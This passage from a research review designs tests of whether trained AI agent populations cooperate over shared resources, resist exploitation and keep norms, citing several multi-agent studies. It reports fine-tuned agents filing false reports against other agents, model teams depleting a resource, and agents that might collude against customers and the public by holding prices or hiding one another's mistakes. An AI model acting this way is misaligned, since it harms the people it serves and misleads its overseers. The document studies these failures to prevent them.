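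The mix of partners follows the experiments of Weis and colleagues, where cooperation failed when agents were told whom they faced. *Learning to Contest* (2026) supports adding exploiters that learn. In its six-agent game, a free-rider trained against the finished agents scored 1.8 to 2.2 if those agents had trained only against a fixed adversary, and about 1.2 to 1.5 if they had trained against learning exploiters. A score near 1 means free-riding brings almost no advantage. The developer could also include copies already fine-tuned on typical customer tasks, though it is a conjecture that this would help.

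Agents need to know who overused the resource to respond to that agent alone, but letting them report one another is risky. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated social media marketing, competing chatbots and a shared fishery. Half the agents had been fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code unrelated to these settings, and any report removed its target. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the fine-tuned agents filed many false reports, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate, perhaps because removing an overfisher left more fish for them.

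Ye and Steinhardt's most consistent remedy gives each agent a reliability score that falls with every false report. With a penalty factor of 3, the score starts at 2/3, drops to 1/3 after one false report and to 1/6 after two. This works better than removing every agent that files a mistaken report, which also punishes honest errors. The developer in the example may not need reports, since the service can count each agent's requests.

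The settings for selection and exploration come mostly from small models and may need adjusting for a population of 100, especially if the agents share a network, as Weng and Lee's agents did.

### A series of tests

The developer should set the pass marks before testing and repeat the whole training process several times, since one population's success could be luck. A control population that never learned to cooperate provides a baseline for the results.

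| Test | What to measure | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Continue training on the same signal** | Restraint, and how the group reacts when the developer forces one agent to overuse | Either declines as updates continue |
| **Switch to individual reward** | The same two measures at regular intervals | Restraint falls towards the control population's level |
| **Train a newcomer against the frozen agents** | The newcomer's harvest | It earns more by overusing than by showing restraint |
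| **Add defectors in rising shares** | The stock, and what original agents and defectors each harvest | The stock falls faster than it would if the original agents never reacted, or defectors keep profiting |
| **Vary b/c, group size and visible history** | Restraint at each setting | It collapses within the range customers will use, or persists when cooperation benefits nobody |
| **Fine-tune on an unrelated task** | All the earlier measures, before and after | They worsen by more than the margin set in advance |

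The first test includes the forced overuse because agents can lose their reaction to defection while still cooperating with one another. In the donation game, agents whose reactions lie between 0.23 and one third should pass the first test and fail the second.

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures for the resource. Survival time is the number of rounds before the stock collapses or an agent starves. Efficiency is the total harvest divided by the largest harvest the resource can sustain. Efficiency alone can mislead, because ten rounds at 150 per cent followed by ten at 50 per cent average to a perfect 100 per cent.

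Piche and colleagues' Advantage Alignment agents passed a test of this kind, but a single exploiter's failure is weak evidence of robustness. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) points out that a trained exploiter gives only a lower bound on what a better one could gain. The paper trains three exploiters by different methods and reports the highest gain. The developer should include exploiters at least as capable as the agents that customers are likely to meet.

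When varying b/c, the developer should include a game in which cooperation is wasteful. If b is 0.8 and c is 1, two cooperators each lose 0.2, so agents that still cooperate are probably following a habit. The developer should also test a wide range of visible history lengths, because CoopShift found that cooperation declined with longer records. Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation in repeated games hardly changed when agents saw two, three or four past rounds, but deployed agents may see hundreds.

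### How many defectors can the group absorb?

Willis and colleagues tested every mixture of "Collective" and "Selfish" strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, drawing 200 groups for each mixture. They suggest that a model's Collective strategies should at least achieve good welfare when in the majority, and that welfare should ideally decline gradually as Selfish strategies are added.

Their growth rule gives a baseline. If a fraction f of the group is always restrained, whatever the others do, and the rest always overuse the resource, the stock settles at (3f − 2)/f² of its maximum, or at zero if f is two thirds or less.

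| Overusers | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 33.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Long-run stock** | 100% | 86% | 63% | 20% | 0% |
| **Total harvest, compared with full restraint** | 100% | 95% | 75% | 27% | 0% |

Under this rule, the stock collapses once a third of the group overuses it, so a majority of restrained agents is not enough to preserve it. In a group of four, one constant overuser cuts the stock to 44 per cent and two destroy it.

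The stock also depends on how agents retaliate. It falls below this baseline if they respond to overuse by overusing as well, but stays above it if the group can suspend an overuser's access. In a donation game, withholding help hurts only one partner, so agents that learn reciprocity there might do harm when they apply it to a common resource. The developer should train and test them on the resource itself.

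### Fine-tuning on an unrelated task

Ye and Steinhardt fine-tuned some models on bad advice or insecure code and, as a control for each, fine-tuned another on good advice or secure code. This separates the effect of the content from the effect of further training. The models trained on the bad data broke the rules substantially more often, and they filed more false reports as the amount of data rose from 1,000 to 20,000 examples.

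These models had not previously been trained to cooperate, so the experiment shows that unrelated data can introduce bad behaviour, but not how quickly such data weakens cooperation that a developer has already trained. The developer could measure this by fine-tuning some copies of the 100 agents on ordinary customer tasks and others on flawed versions of the same tasks, using several amounts of data for each.

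The next tests should vary how many agents in each group are fine-tuned. A fine-tuned agent may show restraint with three original partners, who still react to overuse, but overuse the resource when all four agents are fine-tuned. Testing each fine-tuned agent only with original partners would miss this.

### Partners the agents have never met

All these tests can give misleadingly good results if the agents have only adapted to one another. To address this, *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of multi-agent games, places a trained population in a familiar environment with background agents it did not encounter in training.

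High scores on such a suite do not prove that agents cooperate. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed a Melting Pot contest in which agents from 23 teams faced 51 held-out scenarios. The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that did not require cooperative skills, and the winner used hard-coded rules tailored to particular environments. Developers should therefore report results separately for the scenarios that require cooperation.

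A later contest applied the idea to language models. In it, 25 teams built agents around the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*). The tested agents formed the majority in "resident" scenarios and the minority in "visitor" scenarios. The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure is weak evidence about today's models, but several entrants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than on the held-out ones. The developer therefore needs some partners and scenarios that nobody uses while adjusting the training.

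In the most recent of these tests, *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had eight models play new versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest with hidden rules that agents had to discover, such as which pairs of tools removed which kinds of waste. Five agents played five trials on the same map, keeping notes between trials.

In teams of five copies of one model, fewer agents did the cleaning as the trials went on for most models, and every team eventually stripped the orchard of apples. Claude Opus 5.5 preserved the orchard longest, but from the third trial almost all its agents concluded in their notes that restraint was not worthwhile because the others would take the apples anyway, even though the others were copies of the same model.

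Guo and colleagues then put five different models together. In the cleaning game, Claude went on cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's own, but Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In the orchard, Claude stopped limiting its harvest, and the apples ran out as quickly as in the other models' teams. A lone cooperator could thus supply a public good to its own disadvantage but could not protect a resource that four others were depleting. The experiment covered only three configurations of each game, so small differences between models are uncertain.

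The models' weights stayed fixed during these games, so agents can lose cooperative habits through their notes alone. The developer should run repeated trials with memory switched on, then erase the notes and test again. If cooperation returns, the agents had learned to stop cooperating from the experience recorded in their notes, and retraining their weights may not solve the problem.

### Seeding the population with trained cooperators

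A developer might train only a few cooperative agents and rely on them to influence the rest. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You Only Align Once*, using a game where teams of five discuss and vote on whether to cooperate with another team. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on persuasive arguments for cooperation written by a larger model, Kimi-K2. Putting one such "seed" on a team with four unmodified copies raised the cooperation rate from 24.8 to 62.2 per cent. A seed fine-tuned on general reasoning raised it only to about 41 per cent, and adding more seeds of that kind did not help.

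Hsing and colleagues also ran a public goods game without voting, which is closer to the developer's case. The unmodified agents contributed more on average when there were more seeds.

| Cooperative seeds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contribution by unmodified agents** | 58.5 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 71.8 | 73.4 |

The first seed accounts for about half the increase. Seeding was much less effective in a trading simulation where agents met in pairs. With no seeds, unmodified agents completed 35 per cent of their trades with one another. That figure was 30 per cent when seeds made up 40 per cent of the population, and 38 per cent when seeds made up half.

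To see whether the influence lasted, Hsing and colleagues replaced the seeds with unmodified agents once a team was cooperating steadily. Cooperation fell from 100 to 82.5 per cent in teams that had contained three seeds, and from 92.6 to 64.3 per cent in teams that had contained one. But the remaining agents could still see the results of earlier rounds, and the researchers acknowledge that this record may have kept them cooperating. The researchers suggest testing this with a new game among agents that had previously met a seed.

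A fresh game would be informative only if something carries over from the earlier games. An agent with unchanged weights and an empty context is the same agent it was before it met the seed, so the seed's influence can last only through saved messages or notes, or through further training on the games. The developer could compare agents that keep their notes, agents whose notes have been erased, and agents fine-tuned on transcripts of the seeded games and then tested with empty notes. Only the fine-tuned agents would show whether seeding can change the weights in a lasting way.

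It is also unclear how much the seeds' arguments mattered. When Hsing and colleagues let three seeds announce their votes but not argue, reported cooperation fell from 89 to 50 per cent. But three votes to cooperate are a majority on a team of five, so the seeded team should have cooperated every time. The two teams' combined score was exactly zero, as it would be if one team always cooperated and the other always defected. The 50 per cent may therefore be an average over both teams, in which case the seeded team never stopped cooperating.

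Seeding carries two risks. First, a seed trained to argue for defection cut cooperation from 62 to 13 per cent in a population of Llama models, so one customer's badly tuned agent could also spread its habits. Second, seeds trained to keep cooperating after exploitation may raise cooperation while making the population easier to exploit. Hsing and colleagues favoured examples of this behaviour in their cooperative seeds' training data and removed examples of retaliation, so developers should also test seeded populations against the trained newcomers.

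### Does the population have a norm?

Agents that pass these tests may share a norm of restraint, or they may just be responding to incentives or imitating one another. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, argue that we cannot distinguish these cases from cooperative behaviour alone. On their account, a norm also requires shared expectations about what others typically do and what one ought to do.

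In a test of this, 12 agents played a public goods game in groups of four. Each agent could contribute up to 10 tokens per round, and afterwards privately reported what contribution it considered typical and what contribution it considered appropriate. The experiment used four older or smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

- **Do the agents agree?** When groups could discuss their contributions, the standard deviation of the "appropriate" amounts fell from 1.01 tokens in the first three rounds to 0.32 in the last three. For the "typical" amounts it fell from 0.85 to 0.10.
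- **Do expectations predict behaviour?** For each token by which agents fell short of the amount they called appropriate, they gave about 0.21 more in the next round. The figure for the typical amount was 0.17. With GPT-4o-mini, the appropriate amount had no clear effect.
- **Does the pattern recover?** Muralidharan and colleagues replaced four of the 12 agents with newcomers who considered half the prevailing amount appropriate. After a replacement at round 20, the gap between newcomers and the others nearly closed within five rounds. After one at round 10, part of it remained.

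Asking agents about their expectations also changed the behaviour under study, raising average contributions by 0.58 to 1.39 tokens, depending on the model. Each agent also saw its own earlier answers when deciding what to give, so it may have been trying to stay consistent with them. A developer could avoid both problems by putting the questions to a separate copy of each agent and keeping the answers out of the game. The recovery test should measure what the original agents contribute, because the gap between them and the newcomers would also close if the original agents began giving as little as the newcomers.

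Removing the incentives would help distinguish a norm from a response to punishment. When Gupta and colleagues switched off punishment partway through a simulation of simple rule-based agents, cooperation faded. If the developer's agents also stop showing restraint soon after sanctions end, their cooperation probably depended on them. If restraint continues, it could be a norm or a fixed habit, and examining the agents' expectations would help show which.

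### Cooperation against users and the public

The developer wants the agents to cooperate with one another only in some situations. The pricing algorithms discussed earlier cooperated at their customers' expense. Agents trained together might keep prices high, hide one another's mistakes, or concede too easily when they negotiate on behalf of different customers. A test that measures only the agents' own payoffs would count some of this behavior as success.

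*Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) adds two penalties to an agent's expected payoff. The first penalizes the agent for how much adversarial opponents gain from it, and the second for harm outside the interaction between the two players. In resource games, this harm is depletion of the resource. In auctions, it is allocative inefficiency, meaning the item goes to someone other than the bidder who values it most.

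The auction measure, allocative inefficiency, would miss collusion that lowers the price without changing who wins. Suppose two agents value an item at 10 and 8, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. If they compete, the first wins and pays 8. If the second agrees to stay out and there is no minimum price, the first wins and pays nothing. Allocative inefficiency is zero in both cases because the same bidder gets the item, but the collusion leaves the seller with 8 less. The developer should therefore directly measure the effect on each outsider, including sellers, buyers and other users of the resource.

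Agents also need to protect the customer they work for. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trained models to do this when the two sides held different information. The training reduced one small model's leakage by 43 percentage points against the opponent used in training, and by 38 points against Claude Haiku 4.5, which it had not faced before. Protection learned against one opponent can carry over to another. But these opponents were adversaries, and agents from the same training population might treat one another differently.

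To check for this, the developer could have a customer's agent negotiate both with an agent from the same population of 100 and with an unfamiliar agent that follows the same script of offers and messages, apart from any signs of its origin. The developer would compare the customer's payoff, the private information disclosed and the effect on third parties. The agents fail if the customer or the public does worse when both agents come from the same population. Repeating the test without private messages between the agents would show whether they rely on those messages to coordinate. This proposed test should be run before and after fine-tuning, because customers may change whom their agents favour.
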